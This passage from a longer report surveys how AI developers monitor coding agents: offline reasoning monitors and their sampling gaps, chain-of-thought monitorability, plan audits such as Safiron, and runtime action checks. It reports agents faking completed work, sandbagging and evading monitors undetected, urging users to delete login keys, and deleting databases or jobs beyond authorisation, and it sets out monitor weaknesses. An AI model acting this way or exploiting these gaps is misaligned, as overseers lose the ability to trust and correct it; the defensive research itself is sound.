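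- *Test design.* AISI has reassessed its tests and their environments. Its August plans included checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it in the intended way.

The second change addresses the delay most directly. A monitor that read each proposed action could have seen the text of the pull request, which the network alert could not show, and held the request before it reached GitHub. The first change would limit the damage if the monitor missed something.

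AISI also began scanning its records of about 40,000 past runs, which contain nearly four million messages. The Record reported in August that the scan was under way, while iTnews described it as already done. Neither reported any results.

The two detailed investigations published so far come from organisations with a stake in the outcome. AISI examined its own test and Anthropic examined its own model, although they shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, but METR had not published its review by early December 2026. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, not this one.

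## OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents, and how far written reasoning can be trusted

Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI had been reading other agents' reasoning for months. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor relies heavily on what agents write before they act, so its value depends on how much of their behaviour that text reveals.

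### How OpenAI's monitor works

At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model, on its highest reasoning setting. A review has four steps:

1. After a session, the software gives the monitor everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning and tool calls.
2. The monitor looks for signs of misalignment.
3. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity.
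4. People review the more severe cases.

The review must happen within 30 minutes of the end of the session. The monitor covered 99.9% of employees' coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

OpenAI reported that agents had tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet and manipulate users with planted instructions. In one session, an automated script kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began telling the "user" to delete the folder that holds their login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. A reviewer can see that a person who obeyed would lose their keys without knowing the agent's motive. OpenAI found no real cases of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or sandbagging (deliberately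 doing a task badly). Nearly all the misbehaviour seemed to come from agents' eagerness to finish the task.

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, because employees report only what they notice. Even if they had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 86%, and probably lower for harm that people find hard to spot. When a reader asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against deliberate evasion, a member of the team replied that an agent would first have to devise the evasion, and that the monitor should detect this in the agent's reasoning. This reply assumes that agents write such plans down.

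As in the public-link example in section 1, the 30-minute limit starts only when the session ends, so harm during the session can go undetected for longer. If harm is equally likely at any point, the average delay could reach an hour for a one-hour session and five and a half hours for a ten-hour one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September the internal monitoring of Astra could page people with the power to stop its work. OpenAI also added a similar monitor for outside customers that runs whenever Astra uses tools.

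### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic also reads its employees' agent sessions after the fact, but for much of the traffic it reads only a sample. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. One reads only the agent's responses, including the written reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts, which contain the earlier history of the run.

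| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Responses | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Responses | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, from the most common agent software | Prompts and responses | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and responses | 0.2% |
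| All traffic | Prompts and responses | 0.02% |

The fuller monitor also reads whatever the responses-only monitor flags. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the sampling rates were about the same in Anthropic's August report, but the fuller monitor had switched to Opus 4.8.

The fuller monitor samples a quarter of the actions, but it can also see actions it didn't sample, because each prompt includes what came before. If an agent takes ten actions and the first is harmful, this monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one exchange that includes it. If the last is harmful, the chance is 25%. At the 0.2% rate, a run with 100 tool calls has only an 18% chance of having any exchange read.

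The fuller monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, leaving about one exchange in 2,000, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying. Anthropic's researchers then read about 50 runs a week from both monitors, whereas OpenAI sets a time limit in minutes. If Anthropic's researchers review flags once a week, some could wait for days.

In tests, the fuller monitor flagged all the invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked out as reckless or as security risks. Its recall on one difficult benchmark fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first, which matters for agents that work all day. The responses-only monitor caught 72% of a set of invented reasoning passages. It sometimes missed passages in which the model considered a harmful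 action and then rejected it. These could be useful early warnings, since another agent in the same position might take the action.

A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Others would make recall very low against an agent that knew about them. Anthropic judges the model unlikely to exploit them, but concedes that the protection depends significantly on keeping them secret.

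Three accidents show how such a system can fail to alert researchers to harm. Before April, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage gave priority to catastrophic risks. In the third accident, which ai.rud.is describes based on the August report, Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the employee's agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. A less selective filter might have helped with the first two accidents, but not with the third, because that use wasn't logged.

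The April document also warned that the offline monitors did not cover most evaluations, but said Anthropic kept logs of most evaluations for possible investigation. Three months later, Anthropic used such logs to find the break-ins that nobody had noticed at the time.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

Both companies' monitors benefit from the fact that a language model has to write down intermediate results and read them back to follow a long chain of reasoning. The model writes one token at a time, each in a single pass through the network, and a pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

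In a 2025 position paper, researchers from AI companies and safety organisations argued that this gives people a rare chance to oversee AI systems. If hard tasks require reasoning in text, a model planning something complicated and harmful will probably have to write part of the plan where others can read it. The reader can be a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, as *What is neuralese?* explains. The position paper's backers included research leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

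The argument doesn't require the written reasoning to be complete. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering influences on their answers. It claims only that a model can't use its written reasoning to think through a fact step by step while keeping that fact out of the writing. The model could still act on a simple hidden motive, but it would struggle to work out an elaborate secret plan.

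This would fail if a model could store hidden meaning in its choice of words. To test for that, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, which should have destroyed any such code. The model did just as well. Meaningless filler text also helped the model slightly, apparently because it did extra computation while processing the text, but Anthropic expects this to help little with problems that need many steps in sequence. The paraphrase test covered only maths, so it is weaker evidence about how the model reasons during a long coding session.

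A bigger problem is that an agent can take many harmful actions, such as deleting a folder or falsely claiming to have finished a task, without a long chain of reasoning. For these actions, a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing down what it is about to do, and that habit could change.

The position paper called the opportunity fragile for reasons like this. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several ways it could be lost. Developers may reward models for keeping their reasoning short, or accidentally put pressure on its content. Larger models may need less written reasoning for the same task, and new designs may do more of the reasoning inside the network. The position paper therefore asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to publish the results. In Europe, developers now file these results with the EU's AI Office under its code of practice,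 according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

### Measuring monitorability

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. Reasoning in French may contain everything a monitor needs, but a monitor that can't read French can't use it. The definition also avoids part of the worry about omissions, since a model's reasoning can leave out a great deal and still reveal that the model is about to cheat.

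To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what the agent really did. They use three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- *Process tests* use problems with only a few known solutions. For one physics question, experts listed three, so a model that gets it right has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor looks for it in the reasoning.
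- *Outcome tests* use situations where the result reveals the behaviour. If an agent makes an impossible coding task pass its checks, it must have tampered with something.

Intervention tests have to adjust a monitor's score, because a model may pick the hinted answer by luck. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Of the hinted answers it gives when it sees the hint, at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, are then due to the hint. Nobody can tell which ones, so a monitor gets a perfect recall score if it attributes at least 71% of all those answers to the hint.

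The overall score for most tests is:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A perfect monitor has a g-mean² of 1, and a coin toss has 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here when harm is rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0. On the *StepShield* figures from section 1, the language model scores 0.90 and the text-matching rules score 0.19, which is worse than tossing a coin. G-mean² doesn't show what share of alerts would be correct in practice, because that also depends on how common harm is.

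The researchers compared how well GPT-5 Thinking performed as a monitor when given different parts of an agent's record. It did moderately well with only the tool calls and final answers, much better with only the reasoning, and better still with everything. This supports the design of OpenAI's internal monitor, which reads the full session. But the tests don't cover every way that reasoning can mislead, and Anthropic's offline monitor had dismissed a real attack because Mythos 5 claimed that its surroundings were simulated.

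Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore run a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one briefly, and get similar performance with more visible reasoning, though this would use more computing power. Asking an agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped in many of the tests. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the models of 2025.

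The clearest failures came from tasks where the agent's tools were broken or essential information was missing. Some agents pretended they had finished, and their reasoning contained no sign that they were about to lie. The lie was simple enough to need no planning, which fits the argument that reasoning reveals most when the task is hard.

These scores cover whole runs, so they don't show how early a monitor could have raised the alarm. HarmThoughts, a dataset of 56,931 labelled sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces (an average of 56 per trace), addresses the problem of finding the sentence where harm begins. A monitor that finds this sentence after a tool call has run is too late to stop the call, but one that reads the trace as the model writes it could raise the alarm before the remaining sentences are written.

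### GPT-6 Astra

In March, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but might not stay that way. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the drop affected both monitors that read only the reasoning and those with access to the full record.

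OpenAI also measures whether a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either, so a low score is good. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the results for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. It could also sandbag without being caught, and OpenAI concluded that its monitoring probably couldn't detect covert sandbagging reliably. But when researchers gave Astra a secret maths problem that required written reasoning, a monitor that could see the full record and knew what to look for found it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and that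 the danger is mostly limited to harm that needs little reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that last step. An agent could work through the innocent parts of a harmful task in writing and leave the purpose out, just as someone plotting a revolution could write down train times in a notebook they know the secret police will read. The maths test doesn't rule this out, because its monitor was looking for the secret problem itself.

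How much this matters depends on the harm. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says that monitors that read both reasoning and actions still work reliably, and that monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. If an agent deletes a database, the command will be in the trace, but sandbagging may involve no suspicious action. Even for the database, losing the reasoning would give less warning before the deletion, as in the archive example in section 2.

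Less revealing reasoning also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better behaviour, and it may be, but a model that writes less about its misbehaviour would also get fewer flags. Human review of a random sample of unflagged sessions from both models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

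OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. Critics point to recurrent depth, a design in which Astra passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, which allows more reasoning without text. OpenAI says it uses this technique only a little and that the effect is small. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives five to nine minutes as the figure expected from the model's general ability.

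If recurrent depth is the cause, companies could agree to limit it, but if intelligence alone is the cause, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

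### Training on reasoning by accident

Developers can also make reasoning less informative through mistakes in training. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake the test result" and then does so. If the software that scores its work is given this sentence, it may assign a low score. The model might then learn to stop faking results, but it might instead learn to keep faking them without writing about it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that when OpenAI researchers deliberately rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, the researchers' tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability.

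Anthropic disclosed in April that a technical error had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to its scoring software in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes all involved operating a computer through its screen, office work or a small set of science and maths tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process then.

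The August report gave estimates for more models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the share of training episodes in which the scoring software had access to the reasoning:

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% in April, perhaps because it includes only episodes that Anthropic later used for training. The true shares may be higher. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

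It is hard to say how much damage the leaks did. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one without being noticed. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long reasoning, while earlier models almost never succeeded. In April Anthropic was unsure whether the leak had contributed, and Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the earlier models. thezvi writes that by August Anthropic had concluded that the exposure had made the model substantially harder to monitor, although it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

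The original mistake could also affect later models, because Anthropic has its models imitate transcripts from previous ones early in training. Some of the models earlier in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so later models could learn to leave things out even if no scoring software ever sees their own reasoning.

Anthropic traced the leaks to several configuration errors and, in April, froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software. During the freeze it found various problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Since Anthropic keeps finding new leaks, thezvi doubts that it has fixed the problem completely. OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally trained on reasoning, but it does not believe such direct pressure caused Astra's drop in monitorability.

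When a monitor finds an agent reasoning about cheating, the quickest fix, training the model until the flags stop, could remove the warning without stopping the cheating. Anthropic therefore doesn't train models directly against its monitors. It looks for the cause of the behaviour, such as a faulty task that rewards cheating, and keeps the monitors as an independent check on whether the fix worked.

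### Monitors from the same family

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to monitor their own agents. If the agent and the monitor learned the same bad habits in training, the monitor may see nothing wrong. More worryingly, a monitor may recognise the harm but choose not to report it.

Anthropic considers deliberate cover-ups unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored. They chose a substantial minority without using the scores, for example at random, and found few important misses and no sign of tampering. They also ran small tests in which a model had a reason to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and found nothing worrying. But a Claude model did most of the grading in those tests too, and the scenarios were not very realistic.

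A member of OpenAI's monitoring team agreed that collusion was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, check each session. An older model was trained differently, so it may catch what a newer one misses. Smaller versions of the current model would be cheaper but less independent, because developers train them partly on the larger model's outputs, which may pass on its faults.

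The team's main argument for using the strongest models as monitors is that current agents misbehave mostly because they are fixated on finishing their task. A monitor has a different task, so it has little reason to protect the agent. This makes a deliberate cover-up less likely but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Models from the same family may accept the same poor excuse, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents did when they wrote up the Hugging Face transcripts and adopted the attackers' point of view.

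## Auditing a plan before the agent starts

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning during a run has only until the next tool call to raise an alarm. A plan audit removes that time limit. The agent writes a complete plan, a person or a second model accepts, edits or rejects it, and the agent starts work only after approval. In the archive example from section 2, the plan gave 15 seconds' warning of the deletion. With an audit, the agent would have waited for as long as the reviewer needed.

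Some coding agents let the user review a plan before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, added in 2025, the agent is meant to read the project's files and propose changes, but make none until the user approves. Codex has a planning tool, but it does not by itself make the agent wait for approval.

### Safiron

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, trained a model called Safiron to review plans. They treat a plan as a sequence of tool calls, T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and the audit as a function G:

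G(T) → (verdict, risk type, explanation)

Safiron classifies a plan as either harmless or risky. The eight risk types are privacy violations, financial loss, misinformation or unsafe content, disrupted services, unauthorised actions, attacks from outside, discrimination, and poor record-keeping. Safiron also receives the user's request and a description of the agent's environment. Because it reads the whole sequence of planned steps, it can in principle catch harm that no single call reveals, such as opening a customer file in step 2 and publishing the folder that contains it in step 9.

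Real examples of risky plans are scarce, so the researchers built a generator, AuraGen. One language model invents a harmless request and a plan for it. A model then inserts a risk in one of four ways:

- It changes a single action.
- It replaces several consecutive actions.
- It cuts the plan off partway and adds a harmful ending.
- It replaces the middle of the plan but keeps the last action, so the plan still appears to complete the task.

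Another model scores the result on five criteria, such as whether the later steps still make sense, and a filter discards poor examples. This produced about 20,000 plans, averaging 15 actions each. The researchers used them to train Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The model earned full reward for a correct verdict with the correct risk type, and half for flagging a risky plan but naming the wrong type.

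The proportion of risky plans affected recall more than the number of examples did. Increasing the proportion from 25% to 80% raised recall by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 often added only 2 to 5 points.

### Scores on Pre-Exec Bench

To test Safiron, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, which has 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Eight open-weight models generated the plans and inserted the risks, and the researchers kept a pair of plans only if three human reviewers all approved it. The false positive rates below follow from the accuracy, the recall and the number of plans of each kind. (The paper calls recall "harmful detection precision".)

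| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Correct risk type, among risky plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 95% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8% | 97.8% | 92% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 49% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 31% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 flagged almost every plan. Approving every plan unread would have given an accuracy of 60%, well above GPT-5's. The scoring may be partly responsible. Safiron is instructed to report any risks, including insufficient logging, and a harmless verdict is recognised by the sentence "There are no risks in these actions". If the general models were tested under the same rules, a thorough one could find something to criticise in nearly any plan.

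The general models in the table are also old. Gu and colleagues tested newer models as step-by-step guards, with different instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol intervened in time in 82% of unsafe runs and flagged 17.5% of safe runs. Judging actions is a different task from judging plans, but the result suggests that Safiron's advantage over current models is smaller than it appears in the table.

Safiron is less reliable at explaining its verdicts. It gave the wrong risk type for about a third of the risky plans it caught, and its explanations scored 57% even though the language model grading them was told to be lenient. Someone who uses the explanation to fix a plan may therefore fix the wrong part. False alarms would also be common in ordinary use. If one plan in a hundred were risky, only about 13% of Safiron's alerts would be correct.

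The benchmark also resembles the training data, since both use the same four ways of inserting risks and the same eight risk types. The best filter for the training data was itself trained on the reviewers' decisions about which benchmark candidates to keep. In a separate test, two experts inserted risks by hand into plans for two systems of cooperating agents. Safiron's accuracy was somewhat lower but still above 90%, with help from a second model that converts plans from different formats. That test had only 100 plans per system, and AuraGen had generated the harmless originals.

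### Tests by other researchers

Safiron did less well in other researchers' tests. *HASTE* (2026) used it to guard live agents on Agent-SafetyBench, which supplied the scenarios and tools for Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Safiron cut the rate of unsafe outcomes, averaged over four models, from 51.4% to 40.7%. On a second benchmark, where the attacks extend over several turns, it cut the rate from 65.0% to 36.2%. Safiron beat the other ready-made guards on both benchmarks, although methods that adapted the agent's software to the threats did better on average. Safiron also made the agents less useful. Their average score on tasks they could complete safely fell from 44.5% to 37.2%.

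*ToolSafe* (2026), which presents a rival guard, tested Safiron on single tool calls instead of whole plans. Safiron's recall was between 32% and 56% on three sets of agent runs. The low recall is partly unsurprising, because many of the dangerous calls resulted from malicious instructions that the agent encountered while working, which a plan written beforehand could not contain. But recall was lowest on the set where the users' own requests were often harmful, which a plan audit ought to catch. AuraGen starts from harmless requests and adds the danger afterwards, so Safiron may have been trained on few plans that carry out a harmful request.

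### People as reviewers

A person can apply knowledge that a small model lacks, such as which records the company must keep by law. But people tend to approve plans that look reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked online with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying a credit card bill, booking a repair and setting an alarm. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plans and whether they could intervene while the assistant carried them out.

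Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones. The flawed plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, which He and colleagues think made them convincing. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

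Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. In one task, the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both transactions in one step, but its software could perform only one action per step, so the assistant skipped a transaction. The tutorial had explained this limit. No run succeeded when participants could not edit the plan, and only 10% to 13% succeeded when they could.

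Editing also damaged good plans. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, the success rate fell from about 92% without editing to 78% with it. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and less confidence. The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, so an engineer reviewing a plan for a company's database might do better. The flaws in the plans were ordinary mistakes, and a plan that an agent wrote to deceive would presumably be harder to judge.

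Two newer studies found similar problems when people checked agents' work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants who ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never ran the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their activity and confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had checked enough.

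A company that requires approval could test its reviewers the same way, by occasionally inserting a flawed plan and recording whether anyone rejects it. The number of approvals alone would not show whether reviewers had checked the plans.

### A plan to clean up old records

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up old records in a test database, which programmers use for trying out software. The agent proposes this plan:

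1. Connect to the test database with the credential in the settings file.
2. Find customer records that nobody has changed for two years.
3. Delete them.
4. Report the number of deletions.

The reviewer notices that there is no backup and adds one before step 3. The credential is labeled "test", so the reviewer accepts it. The agent starts work, but the test database doesn't respond. The agent finds a second address in the settings file, tries the same credential there and gets in. The second address is for the live database, which the company's customers depend on. The agent makes the backup, deletes 40,000 records and reports that the cleanup succeeded.

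The table lists what an audit could have caught, including some problems that did not arise in this run.

| Problem | What the plan contains | Could an audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires the company to keep the records | A step to delete them | Yes, if the reviewer knows the law |
| The credential has more permissions than the task needs | The name of the credential | Yes, if the reviewer looks up its permissions |
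| There is no backup | No backup step | Yes, if the reviewer looks for missing steps |
| The credential also opens the live database | Nothing | Only if someone tests the credential first |
| The agent switches to the live database | Nothing | No |
| The agent's query also selects recent records | A correct description of the search | Only if the plan includes the query |

Missing steps may be harder for a model to catch than forbidden ones. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models mainly look for forbidden actions, and a missing backup is not an action. None of AuraGen's four methods simply removes a necessary step, so Safiron's training data may contain few plans made dangerous by an omission. Studies of human reviewers do include omissions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, planted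 missing, unnecessary and misordered steps in AI-generated plans for writing tasks. A company could deal with the most predictable omissions by requiring a backup step in any plan that deletes data.

The shared credential is a different kind of problem, because neither the agent nor the reviewer knew about it when the plan was approved. An agent that investigates before it plans, without permission to change anything, might discover such a fact in time, but it can't discover everything. In several of the 2026 incidents, too, the problem emerged only after the run had started. Mythos 5 decided to upload its malicious package only after dozens of actions, and the early version of Opus 4.6 left its task only after losing contact with its target. An audit at the start of either run would probably have found an ordinary hacking exercise.

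An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a correct plan. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of the 717 tasks with top-rated plans still ended in a wrong result. In almost all of these failures, the assistant either got a detail of an action wrong, such as a value, or failed to produce a valid action at all. Safiron avoids some of this uncertainty by reading plans that already list each tool call. Many agents can't write such a plan in advance, because they choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. An agent that hasn't yet looked at the database may not be able to plan in more detail than "Delete them".

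### Comparing actions with the approved plan

An approved plan can remain useful after work begins if software compares each proposed action with it. For the cleanup, the software could store the name of the test database, the one table the agent may change and a limit of, say, 5,000 deletions. If the agent tried to connect to the live database, the software could pause the attempt because the name would not match. The limit would catch a query that selected far too many records, even in the right database, but not one that selected 3,000 of the wrong records.

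This works only if the plan is specific. If the reviewer had approved "clean up old records", deleting records from the live database would have matched the plan. Somebody also has to store the approved plan where the agent can't rewrite it. AgentTrace, the logging package from section 2, stores plans and actions in the same trace, which would let an investigator compare them afterwards. Preventing the deletion requires comparing the command with the plan before it runs.

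*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that comes close to this. It receives the agent's current plan and the proposed tool call with its arguments, then passes the call, blocks it or sends back a correction. However, the current plan may no longer be the one a reviewer approved. If the agent in the example had rewritten step 1 to name the live database, its connection would have matched the new plan. *OSGuard* (2026) avoids this weakness by comparing each action with the user's original instruction. It blocks actions that are unsafe or unrelated to the instruction. But an instruction contains less detail than a plan, so more actions will appear to fit it.

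Tests of LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard, suggest how much a fixed reference helps. One part of the guard checks whether the agent's reasoning has departed from what the user asked for, and stops the run if it has. Another filters the text the agent receives. *ToolSafe* tested the two together on GPT-4o agents that encountered malicious instructions while working. On one benchmark, the share of runs in which the agents carried out those instructions fell from 56% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell only from 27% to 24%. On another, the attackers' success rate fell from 80% to 19%. The filter probably accounts for some of the reduction in successful attacks.

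LlamaFirewall helped much less in the *HASTE* tests on Agent-SafetyBench, where it reduced unsafe outcomes only from 51.4% to 46.5%. Many of that benchmark's tasks cannot be completed safely, so an agent can do what the user asked and still cause harm. A check for departures from the task has little to detect in such cases. Checking an agent's actions against an approved plan would have the same limit. If the reviewer missed a danger in the plan, an agent that followed the plan exactly would still pass.

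### When the agent keeps replanning

Agents often have good reasons to change their plans. A file may be missing, or a test may fail and reveal a different bug. Software that paused the agent whenever it departed from the plan would interrupt a lot of useful work, so the agent needs a way to get a new plan approved.

Frequent approvals take a lot of time. If the agent in section 1, which took 360 actions in two hours, rewrote its plan every 30 actions, a reviewer would have 12 plans to check. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take two hours, as long as the run itself. Safiron would be much faster, since it can judge about 33 plans a second on eight H100 chips. But with a false positive rate of 7% per plan, a harmless run would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent, compared with 7% if there were only one plan. Successive versions of a plan are usually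 similar, so Safiron might make the same mistake about all of them.

A person who has to approve 12 similar plans is also likely to read the later ones less carefully. A company could reduce the number of approvals by setting limits when it approves the first plan. The agent could then reorder its steps or try another query without asking, but would need approval to use a different database, gain new permissions or delete more than the agreed number of records. In the cleanup example, the switch to the live database was the only change that needed a person's attention.

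The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* applies a similar idea to individual tool calls. It lets the agent revise its plan and try again a set number of times. If the problem remains, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the run and the guard's earlier feedback. This gives the reviewer more information than a revised plan alone, though someone still has to be available to respond.

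He and colleagues suggest letting the agent carry out its plan in a simulation first, so that people can review the results along with the plan. Simulating the cleanup on copies of both databases could have exposed the shared credential before any real records were at risk. This would have worked only if the copies used the same credentials as the originals and the test copy also failed to respond, because otherwise the agent would have had no reason to try the second address.

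## Checking each action before it runs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In April 2026, a Claude-powered agent in the Cursor code editor deleted a production database at PocketOS despite explicit safety instructions in its configuration, according to Claw Times.

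A delete command can finish within seconds, so an offline monitor that met OpenAI's 30-minute limit would have flagged both cases only after the data was gone. A plan audit might not have saved the branches either, since deleting old branches sounds like a reasonable plan.

A runtime check can prevent such harm, but it is useful only if it misses few dangerous actions, stops few harmless ones and doesn't slow the agent too much.

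### Three checks in use

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer a check for their coding agents, and Anthropic has a stricter one for its own evaluations. The miss rates below are for "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to finish its task by doing something the user didn't authorise.

| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode | Anthropic's evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls | Not given |
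| Actions it checks | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Most actions except read-only tools and edits to project files | Tool calls in evaluations |
| After a flag | Agent gets the reason and can try a safer way | Agent gets the reason and can try a safer way | Task ends and a person gets an alert |
| Flags before the agent must stop | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 1 |
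| Miss rate | 9.7% of invented cases | 17% of 52 real cases | Not given |
| False alarms | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of real tool calls | Not given |

**Auto-review.** *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the check with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox, without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

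The reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts without changing anything. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when an action is denied, the agent is told not to seek the same result through a workaround. The user can override a denial for only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may deny it again.

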